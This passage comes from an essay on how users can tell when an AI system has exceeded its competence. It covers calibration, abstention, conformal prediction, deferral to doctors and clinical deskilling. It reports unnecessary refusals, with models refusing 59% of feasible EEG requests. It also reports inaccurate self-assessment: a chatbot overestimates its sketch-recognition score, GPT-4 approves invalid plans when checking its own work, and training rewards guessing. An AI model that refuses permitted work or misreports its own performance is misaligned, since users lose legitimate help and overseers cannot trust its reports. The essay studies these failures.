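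Laypeople may also fail to notice that they aren't competent to judge. Grundmann cites research by Justin Kruger and David Dunning suggesting that people who lack a skill tend to think they have it. They judge their own competence partly by how easily an answer comes to them, which is a poor guide in a subject they don't know. So a user may miss a system's mistakes and may also replace right answers with wrong ones.

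### Whether an authority must be knowable

Raz held that an authority is legitimate only if the people under it can find out that it is. They must be able to learn by reasonable inquiry that they do better by following it and that they shouldn't decide the matter for themselves. Someone who obeys a good authority with no reliable way to tell that it is good has merely been lucky. How far people should inquire depends on how much they stand to gain.

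Raz was writing about authority over action, but his requirement also matters for AI systems. Suppose two companies sell programs that assess moles, and the programs are right equally often, but only one company lets outsiders test its program. Both programs may meet Jäger's definition of an authority for a patient, since both may be in a much better position than the patient to get the truth. Only the program open to testing can meet Raz's requirement, because nobody outside the other company can find out how good its program is.

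Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can meet this requirement. She argues that the normal justification thesis shows only that people do better by acting as if an authority were legitimate, not that it is legitimate. She uses Raz's own distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. She illustrates the distinction with Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes a very tall ladder is stable but won't climb it until she has checked.

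This objection seems weak. On Raz's theory, an authority is legitimate mostly because it meets the conditions, so a person who knows that it meets them knows nearly everything about its legitimacy. The gap is smaller still for authority over belief, because evidence that a program is right about 95% of moles is evidence about the truth. But the ladder example is useful. A patient can believe a program that calls his mole harmless and still have a dermatologist look at it, because so much depends on the answer.

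Placani also points out that people can't test whether an authority brings them closer to what reason requires unless they have some idea of what reason requires, which Raz never fully explains. How serious this is depends on the question. A biopsy can show whether a program was right about a mole. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may never get a result to compare with the advice, so she may never learn that the question was beyond the chatbot.

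Placani also raises an objection from the legal philosopher Margaret Martin, that Raz seems to require two incompatible things. His conditions require people to keep assessing whether an authority serves them well, but the pre-emption thesis requires them to set aside the reasons they would use to assess it. A user can partly avoid this conflict by judging the system and the case at different times. A radiologist might follow a program's reading of today's scan even if she disagrees with it, then compare the program's answers with the biopsy results at the end of the month.

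### Knowing enough to ask

De George thought that a person who grants someone authority in a field must at least know enough about it to know that the other person knows more. In *Ogden Notebooks*, the theologian Ogden quotes De George's example of moral guidance. A person who understands what it is to think in moral terms can judge from his own experience who is able to guide him. Without that understanding, he may do as he is told out of habit or fear, but he isn't seeking moral guidance.

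Ogden suggests that very little knowledge can be enough. A person who can ask a question and cares about the answer knows enough about the field to understand an answer. They also know that anyone who has the answer knows more than they do.

Understanding a question and its possible answers may be enough to start trusting a source, but it is not enough to notice when the source fails. A patient who asks whether his mole is cancerous understands the question, and both "yes" and "no" make sense to him. To notice a wrong answer, he needs evidence that makes one answer look less likely, and he has to get it without learning dermatology.

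People who know the circumstances of a case can often tell, before a system answers, that it may be outside its domain. A man who photographs his mole for a program that checks for skin cancer may not be able to tell a melanoma from a freckle, but he knows that his skin is dark, that he took the picture in a dim bathroom, and that the mole is under a tattoo. If the maker has published what it tested the program on, he can see that his case is unlike those tests. A hospital that has just bought a new scanner, or started using an old program for screening, can make the same comparison.

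### Answers that are cheap to check

Goldman distinguishes esoteric claims, whose truth only experts can determine, from exoteric ones, whose truth a layperson can determine too. An esoteric claim can become exoteric, as a prediction of a comet's return does on the night the comet is due. Likewise, few people can work out why a car won't start, but anyone can tell whether it starts after the repair. Goldman adds that many such problems have thousands of possible answers, so a source that keeps solving them is very unlikely to be guessing.

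Users can often check an AI system's answer right away, with little or none of the knowledge it took to find it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes most people several minutes, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check the answer takes much less time. Someone who asks a chatbot for a court decision can look it up in a legal database, and someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it on three rows she has worked out by hand.

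Other answers take a lot of work to check, or nobody can check them in time. A patient can't try two cancer treatments and compare the results. A summary of a 300-page contract may leave out an important clause, and the only sure way to find out is to read the contract, which the summary was meant to avoid. Omissions are generally harder to catch than false statements because the reader has nothing to look up.

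A model's good record on answers that are easy to check is weak evidence about the answers nobody has checked, especially since developers can train a model more easily on problems whose answers a computer can verify. The model may well be better at the questions its users can check than at those they can't.

### A second opinion

Disagreement among experts, which Grundmann calls social evidence, is the reason for doubt that laypeople can use most widely. A patient who learns that most physicians reject his own physician's advice has a good reason to reject it too, even if he can't follow the medical arguments.

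Goldman explains that a second source's agreement with a first adds support for a claim only if the second source would have been more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. A guru's devoted follower will repeat whatever the guru believes, true or false, so his agreement adds no support, and neither does that of a thousand more such followers.

Two language models may make the same mistake even if neither follows the other, because their developers train them on much of the same text and the mistake may be common in it. The effect can be large. Suppose two models each answer yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, whenever one model is wrong, there is an 80% chance that the other is wrong too.

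| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| How often the models agree | 82% | 96% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 99% | 92% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second contradicts | 90% | 20% |

If the two models mostly make the same errors, a user who finds that the second model agrees with the first should become only slightly more confident, going from 90% to 92%. Disagreement is rare, but it should lower the user's confidence from 90% to 50%, because each model is equally likely to be the one that is wrong. A second model is therefore worth asking mainly because it might disagree. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots hardly helps, which is true when they agree, but he underrates how much a user learns when they don't.

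Goldman describes two ways a second source can deserve extra weight. It can reach its conclusion independently, as when two witnesses see the same crime from different windows, or it can critically examine the first source's reasons. A user's best second opinion therefore comes from something that works differently. A legal database is a better check on the court decisions a chatbot cites than another chatbot is, just as the Royal Majesty's radio receiver was a better check on its GPS than the alarm was.

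The number of people who agree on an answer can also be misleading. Grundmann imagines an expert in mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If all 1,000 work independently and get the same result, their result outweighs the expert's. The calculation is correct, but people who get a problem wrong often do so for the same reason. In the Monty Hall puzzle, most people see no point in switching doors, so a large crowd would outvote the mathematicians and be wrong.

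### Contradictions, other fields and first-hand knowledge

A layperson can also spot a contradiction in what a source says. In an example that Grundmann borrows, five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and one announces that each owes €450. The others can tell this is wrong without redoing the division, because a share can't be larger than the whole. A user can likewise notice that the items in a budget don't add up to its total, or that a biography dates someone's graduation before his birth.

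A user can check a language model for contradictions by asking the same question in different words in a new conversation. If the model recommends a drug in one conversation and warns against it in the other, at least one answer is wrong, and she can stop relying on the model for this question without knowing which. Consistent answers don't show that the model is right, since it can repeat the same mistake every time. The test is also of little use with a program that only labels moles "harmless" or "suspicious", though a user could photograph the same mole again and see whether the result changes.

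Some of a system's claims conflict with what the user knows from another field. Grundmann considers a weather forecaster who predicts that it will rain potatoes. A layperson can't dispute her meteorology, but he can point out that potatoes grow underground, where no updraft is likely to reach them. Most users of AI systems are experts in something, if only their own town or job. A resident who gets directions over a bridge that closed last year can tell they are wrong without knowing how the navigation software works.

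First-hand knowledge can also show a user that a system has exceeded its domain. A patient knows he is in pain whatever his scans show. The lookouts on the Royal Majesty did not need to understand satellite navigation to know that they had seen blue and white water. A driver who sees a stationary lorry ahead has the same kind of reason to brake, whatever her car is doing.

These grounds are strong because they don't depend on the system, but they cover only a small part of what a system can get wrong. A plausible misdiagnosis doesn't contradict anything the patient knows, and most experts couldn't disagree with it without seeing the scan. So a user who finds no contradiction has learned only that the answer lacks one kind of flaw.

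### Who measured it, and lately

Goldman also suggests that laypeople consider whether a source has an interest in the answer, which they can do without understanding the subject. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company that sells an AI system has a financial interest in it, even though the system itself has none. Often the company has also run the tests, and a buyer can ask who paid for a test without being able to assess it.

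Users can also keep a track record of the system's errors, which Goldman thinks may be a layperson's best evidence. Suppose a bookkeeper checks one in ten of the invoices that a program has sorted. If the program gets 5% of them wrong, she will find a mistake about once in every 200 invoices sorted. If an update raises the error rate to 30%, she will find one in about every 33. She can notice that change within a week or two without knowing what the developers altered, but only if she keeps checking when nothing seems wrong, which the experiments on complacency suggest most people don't do.

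### Why seeming absurd is not enough

A true claim can seem absurd, as the rope around the equator shows, and Grundmann concludes that seeming absurd is not in itself a reason to reject what an expert says. He also cites the collapse of the World Trade Center towers in 2001. Each tower took about 14 to 16 seconds to come down, while an object falling freely from the top would have taken about 9. Some people found such a fast collapse so incredible that they concluded someone must have planted explosives, but according to the experts' simulations, the towers should have fallen about that fast.

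He also thinks the impression is biased against experts in particular. Claims seem absurd when they clash with what people already believe or are hard to understand. Both often apply to new scientific results, so laypeople will find many true ones absurd.

Grundmann still wants patients to be able to refuse a prescription of 4,000 pills an hour. He argues that a patient would have heard of such prescriptions if physicians ever gave them, and so can infer that other physicians disagree. He concedes that accepting the advice might be rational in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion. That concession seems unnecessary, because the patient could still reject the advice on the arithmetic alone, since 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second.

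A user's impression that an answer is absurd should probably count for something. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and half of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones look absurd to the user. She will find 63 answers absurd, of which 25 are wrong and 38 are right. If she rejects all 63, she will discard more right answers than wrong ones. But about 40% of these answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all the answers, so they are the ones to check first. By checking them, she would find half of the system's mistakes.

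Grundmann would compare a user's impression that an answer is absurd to the look of objects under a red lamp, which is no evidence of their colour. The comparison holds if right and wrong answers are equally likely to look absurd, as they may be to a layperson reading about relativity. But wrong answers may look absurd more often, and this is more likely with AI systems than with human experts, because AI systems sometimes make mistakes that no competent person would make, such as ChatGPT's mistake about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. A user can therefore treat absurdity as a reason to look for better evidence, such as a contradiction or a second opinion. She should also remember that mistakes that look absurd are the easier ones to recognise.

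### Citations that look like support

Many AI systems now cite sources that users can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what doctors do with such citations. The team built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, passes them to a language model, and displays the model's answer with the passages it used.

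Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported that answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. They then kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them that CORA would be wrong on some questions.

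The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. On the two reliance measures from automation bias research, they adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right.

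Those averages conceal a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a passage supported it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that are about the right disease or drug but don't contain the evidence needed to settle the question. Such a passage can be worse than none because it makes the answer look already verified.

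The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But the physicians would have done better by always following CORA, regardless of citations. The table covers 219 disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right. The physicians' final answers were right in 141 of them, whereas copying CORA would have given them 171 right answers. Even when they saw no support, CORA was right twice as often as they were, and by rejecting its answers they kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections.

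Citations didn't make these physicians less accurate. The danger is for a clinic that relies on its doctors to catch the system's remaining errors, because they will catch the badly supported ones but miss most of those that come with a relevant-looking passage. As systems get better at finding relevant passages, errors that come with one will probably make up a larger share of those that remain.

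The figures for resistance are rough because they rest on only 23 and 25 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. Those intervals are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more serious problem is that the comparison is observational. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and each physician judged the passages herself after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who doubted her own answer may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to change her mind, which would explain part of the difference. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to the gain in accuracy, or how much the physicians would have gained just from thinking again.

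Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, only match their topic, or contradict them. They also suggest that systems indicate when a search has found little, and whether a source establishes the answer or only shares its subject. Until systems do this, a reader can ask whether a passage would read differently if the rival answer were correct. For instance, a paragraph that describes both types of rosacea isn't evidence for one over the other.

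### Fluent and confident answers

A confident tone, unlike a citation, gives the user nothing to examine. Goldman allows that quick, smooth answers to objections may be a sign of expertise, since the debater may have thought about them before, but he adds that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. A language model answers almost any objection within seconds, so the speed and polish of its answers don't show which subjects it has mastered.

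Magnus argues that a chatbot's "certainly" or "perhaps" can vary independently of whether its claim is right. If so, a hedge is not a reliable sign that the system has exceeded its domain. Developers can train models to hedge when they are likely to be wrong, but a user can't tell from the wording whether that training has worked.

Experiments suggest that people rely on these signals. In a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which people said they trusted answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random. In another study they cite, heatmaps that highlight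 parts of an image made radiologists quicker to accept an AI system's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

If, as research on absurdity suggests, statements that are hard to take in tend to feel false, then a false statement in clear, well-organised prose lacks one of the cues that would normally make a reader stop. This matters most for laypeople who have no other cue, whereas a pathologist can check a claim about a slide by looking at the slide.

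### Whether reliance erodes the skill to notice

Most adults already have the habits needed to look up a court decision or add up a column. Catching a program's mistake on a scan requires training in reading scans, and a doctor may lose some of that skill if the program does most of the looking.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The researchers compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in colonoscopies done without the software, during the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

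*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the software arrived. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the fall, these doctors would have missed adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined unaided.

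The cause is uncertain, because the researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the patients may have differed between the periods, or that detection may have varied with the season or drifted for other reasons. The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. Part of that pattern could be luck, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without the software.

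Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and stopped searching as actively, rather than lost a skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and it would be strange to forget in three months how an adenoma looks. Less active searching would also fit the attention account of complacency, and a doctor could probably recover a habit of searching much faster than a lost skill.

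Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors find growths without the software, not how many of the software's misses they catch. But when the software misses a growth, the doctor has to find it as though she were working alone, so a doctor who has become worse at finding growths unaided is likely to be worse at catching the software's misses too.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that directly measured a loss of clinical skill after exposure to AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence as scarce, and adds that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on whether the software improves detection as much as the early randomised trials suggested. If the benefit is small, even a modest loss of skill could cancel it.

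One small study points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors into independent practice and found better results among those who had trained with the software. Six doctors are too few to rule out differences in talent. But both findings could be true, since a beginner can learn from software that points out growths she would have missed, while an experienced doctor has less to learn from it and could lose more skill by looking less carefully. A hospital could find out which is happening to its staff by having them do some colonoscopies without the software every month and recording what they find. This practice might also prevent some of the loss of skill.

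## What a system can signal about its own limits

A system can make up for some of what its users fail to notice by warning them when it is likely to be wrong. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver gave a correct warning, though nobody saw it. Engineers can build a circuit to detect the loss of a satellite signal, which is a definite event. There is no such event when a machine-learning program receives a scan it can't interpret, so engineers have to estimate the program's reliability from the scores it produces, the inputs it receives and its record on earlier cases.

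### Calibrated confidence

Most classifiers attach a number to each answer, such as 90% for "tumour". Calibration is agreement between this stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, so a well-calibrated program is right about 90 times in every 100 when its confidence is 90%. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and, to keep things simple, only ever gives one of three levels of confidence:

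| Stated confidence | Scans | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 490 (98%) | 1 point |
| 90% | 300 | 264 (88%) | 2 points |
| 75% | 200 | 130 (65%) | 10 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of scans at each level. Here it is (500 × 1 + 300 × 2 + 200 × 10) / 1,000, or 3.1 percentage points.

Developers can often reduce this error afterwards by using cases with known answers to correct the numbers, for example by replacing 75% with 65%. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports that this method reduced one kidney-disease model's calibration error from 34.5 points to 2.2.

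Useful confidence scores need a low calibration error, but they also need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The program in the table is right on 884 of the 1,000 scans. If it gave every scan a confidence of 88.4%, its calibration error would be zero, but a doctor couldn't use the scores to decide which scans to check.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Low confidence can be a sign that an input is unlike anything in the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the standard test for this to a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which flags an input when the classifier's highest score is low. The test is simple to run, but it can easily miss such inputs. A classifier's scores must add up to 100%, so a program whose only labels are "harmless" and "suspicious" has to split its score between them even for a photograph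 of a carpet, and it may give 99% to one of them.

Engineers can also train several copies of a program from different random starting points and look for inputs on which the copies disagree. The copies will usually agree on cases like those they were trained on and are less likely to agree on other cases. But they can share a mistake. If they all learned to diagnose pneumonia from a label in the corner of the X-ray, they will agree about every image with that label, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

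Comparing this month's inputs as a group with the training data could catch that problem by showing that labels had become far more common, but it would not show whether the change affected the answers.

### Answering only above a threshold

Once a program has a useful measure of confidence, its owner can let it answer only when confidence is high enough. This is selective prediction, and the program's refusal to answer the remaining cases is abstention. With the program from the table, a hospital could choose among three rules:

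| The program answers | Scans answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Scans left for a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 116 | 11.6% | 0 |
| At 90% confidence or more | 800 | 46 | 5.8% | 200 |
| At 99% confidence | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 500 |

A higher threshold lowers the error rate but gives doctors more scans to read. Under the strictest rule they read 500, including 394 that the program would have got right. Real classifiers show the same trade-off. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When their program labelled only the 60% of images it was most confident about, its top five guesses missed the right label 2% of the time.

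The best threshold depends on how serious mistakes are, as Chow showed in 1970. Suppose a hospital considers a mistake nine times as bad as having a doctor read a scan, and its doctors make no mistakes. It should then leave a scan to a doctor whenever the program has more than a one in nine chance (11%) of being wrong. The program is wrong on 12% of the scans in the middle group, so a doctor should read them. But its stated confidence of 90% implies an error rate of only 10%, and this two-point calibration gap would lead a hospital that trusted the stated figure to let the program answer instead.

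### Conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a program can list several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a way of making the list long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, set out the method and its limits. A simple version has four steps:

1. Collect 999 cases with known answers that the program didn't train on. These are the calibration cases.
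2. For each case, record the score the program gave to the right answer.
3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest and find the 900th. Suppose it is 20%.
4. For a new case, list every answer that scores at least 20%.

If a program gives a mole a 55% chance of being melanoma, a 35% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being a third condition, its list of likely diagnoses contains the first two. A long list shows the doctor that the program can't determine the diagnosis.

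If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The right answer goes on the list if it scores at least as high as the 900th calibration case, and the chance of that is 900 in 1,000, or 90%. This holds even if the program's confidence is badly calibrated, but it requires that the new case could have changed places with any of the calibration cases without affecting the probabilities.

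The guarantee is also only an average. In a test by Mehrtens and colleagues on seven skin conditions, the lists met the target overall, but they included the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. When there are only two possible answers, a list with both always includes the right one but is useless. A program could meet a 90% target by listing both answers for 90% of patients and only the wrong answer for the other 10%. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes a similar point about numerical predictions and concludes that a system whose ranges become too wide to guide a decision needs a reliable way to abstain.

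### Referral to a person

Abstaining helps only if whoever takes over does better. If the program is wrong on 12% of the scans in the middle group and doctors are wrong on 15%, sending those scans to doctors adds errors. Developers can train a system on cases that record both the right answer and a doctor's answer, so that it can learn which cases to refer to a person. Engineers call this learning to defer, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that it differs from plain abstention because it usually models the human expert's performance too.

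A system's model of the expert it defers to can go out of date. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most systems of this kind assume the expert's reliability never changes, though people get tired. Their system looks at the expert's recent results before deciding whether to refer a case, and it adapted better than earlier methods in their tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech.

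Learned referral can also go wrong in ways that a simple threshold doesn't. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five based on measures of uncertainty. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye. If a method refers the right cases, accuracy on the rest should rise as it refers more. For the learned methods, accuracy rose at first but began to fall once one method referred more than about 15% of cases and the other more than about 40%. One of them had learned to refer mostly patients with glaucoma, whether or not it would have diagnosed them correctly. Accuracy rose as it should for three of the five uncertainty methods, but for another it fell with every increase in referrals, so a threshold isn't automatically safe either.

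### When the system leaves its domain

All these methods use a program's record on earlier cases to predict how it will do on the next one. In the example, the 2% error rate at a threshold of 99% is the program's past error rate on such scans. If the next scans come from a different kind of patient or machine, the error rate may rise without any fall in confidence, so the warning can fail when the user most needs it.

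Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with tissue slides from five clinics. They trained and calibrated programs on slides from three, where the lists contained the right answer as often as promised. The guarantee failed at the other two clinics, and also when the researchers kept the original clinics and changed only how common tumours were.

Eniolade's results were much worse. Five models trained on records from a hospital in India perfectly distinguished patients with kidney disease from those without it in a test on 61 other patients from the same data. For four of the five, the lists of possible answers produced by conformal prediction also met their target of containing the right answer 90% of the time. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, the lists contained the right answer only 21% to 25% of the time, and the calibration error rose from at most 2 points to at least 68.

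This test was deliberately harsh. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing for the Boston patients, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. Kidney disease was also much less common in Boston (24% of patients, compared with 62.5%). But a good warning system should warn people in harsh conditions, and some of these models didn't. One gave a single definite answer for every Boston patient and was right about 23 of the 97, the same number it would have got right by diagnosing kidney disease in everyone. Another did better, giving an empty list for 53% of the Boston patients because no answer reached its cutoff, compared with 3% in the Indian data. A doctor could have taken so many empty lists as a sign that something was wrong.

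A system can detect that its inputs have changed without detecting whether the change has harmed its predictions, because the same change can ruin one program and leave another unharmed. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight prediction tasks from one company's supply chain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models produced lists of possible answers, and the share of lists that contained the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. Standard tests for changed inputs raised an alarm for all eight tasks, and the strength of the alarm was almost no help in predicting the size of the fall. On the tasks that failed worst, the models became more confident.

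Lee found that a better predictor is how heavily a model relies on its most important input. A model that gets half its predictive power from one input is likely to predict poorly if that input changes, much like a pneumonia program that relies on the label. But this predictor also raised two false alarms among the eight tasks, and it worked well for only one family of models.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate on cases from the new setting. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee at the two new clinics with 1,000 labelled images. A hospital has to realise that it needs to recalibrate, and someone has to label the images. Recalibration also can't fix a program that no longer works. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried photographs from a camera that was new to their models, none of the models detected glaucoma acceptably, so it was pointless to ask which cases they should refer. For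 known boundaries, a written rule is more dependable than any of these estimates. For example, software can read the scanner's model number and reject images from a machine that nobody has tested.

### How well language models judge themselves

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, how likely their answers were to be right. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right.

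The average combines overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others. In one test, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. This can be checked against life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the real probability was under 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 81%, and the real probability was 92%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern is bad for users because the models' stated confidence is most inflated where they are weakest.

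Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for other models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and admits to being only 25% sure scores 0.1875 on average. Five models did worse than that. The two best scored 0.103, slightly ahead of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. One volunteer is a weak standard of comparison. The Brier score also rewards knowing the answers, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

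Newer models can still be far too confident on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed 13 as unsuitable, and the model's average stated chance of success on the other 87 was 62%. It settled nine (10%), which is impressive but far fewer than the roughly 54 its estimates implied.

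Part of this gap probably comes from how the list was made. If a model selects problems by its own estimated chance of solving them, the list will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The estimates were still of some use for choosing between problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence doesn't even help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the narrow task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to being right or was higher for wrong answers. Stated confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. So a user can't assume that if a model's confidence is informative about life expectancy, it will also be informative about authorship.

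Models may not learn from their results either. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after several tasks. People lowered their estimates after doing badly, but the chatbots generally didn't. A version of Google's Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Gemini has improved much since then, but the example shows why asking a model how well it did can't replace checking its work.

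An outside check can catch errors that a system fails to flag itself. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. Only 40 of its first 100 plans were valid. When an ordinary program checked each plan against the rules and sent back the errors, GPT-4 eventually produced 88 valid plans. When GPT-4 did the checking itself, it approved 38 of 45 invalid plans. Current models would solve this puzzle much more easily, but the rule-checking program has the advantage that it doesn't share the planner's mistakes.

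### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can answer 60 of the 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores about 70 and gives about 30 wrong answers. Developers who train models to do well on such tests, or choose between models by their scores, will end up with models that guess.

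Giving partial credit for abstaining can discourage guessing. If "I don't know" scores 0.4 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 40%. But Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this can go badly wrong in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the rewards. Early in training, a model may solve only 10% of the problems, so it scores more by abstaining every time. It then hardly ever tries a problem and has almost no successes to learn from. In one test, a program learning to navigate mazes gave up on every maze when the reward for giving up was 0.3 or more, and stopped giving up entirely when the reward was 0.1.

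Arora and colleagues avoided this by giving extra weight to successes when they are rare. They then trained a small model on maths problems, with instructions that told it how cautious to be. On a hard American school competition, the model got 79.1% of the problems wrong when told always to attempt an answer and 8.9% wrong when told to be careful. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If it attempted every problem when told to, about 21% of its answers were right, compared with about two-thirds when it was told to be careful. Under the careful instruction it left nearly three-quarters of the problems unanswered, but it would have got most of those wrong.

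Reasoning training without such a reward can make abstention worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, left out necessary information or rested on a false premise. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Stating a probability on request is a different task from declining to answer unprompted, so this result need not contradict the finding that reasoning models were better calibrated on life expectancy. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but still fail to abstain. If so, training models to use information they already have may supply some of the missing warnings.

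### Refusing requests that are feasible

A system that refuses every request never gives a wrong answer, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only wrong answers. In *What the LLM Should Not Say*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals. They build a device that records electrical activity in the brain (EEG) through seven electrodes at the back of the head, so it can measure rhythms there but nothing at the front. They wrote 36 requests, 17 of which were feasible, at least with caveats, and gave them to two language models.

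With only a general instruction to help with EEG, the models accepted no infeasible requests, but they refused in 20 of their 34 answers to feasible ones (59%). When they also received documents about the device, its software and the limits of what it can show, they refused in only 6 of 34 (18%) but accepted one infeasible request. Xu and colleagues report that refusals of feasible requests fell from 27.8% to 8.3%, apparently as shares of all 72 answers, including those to infeasible requests.

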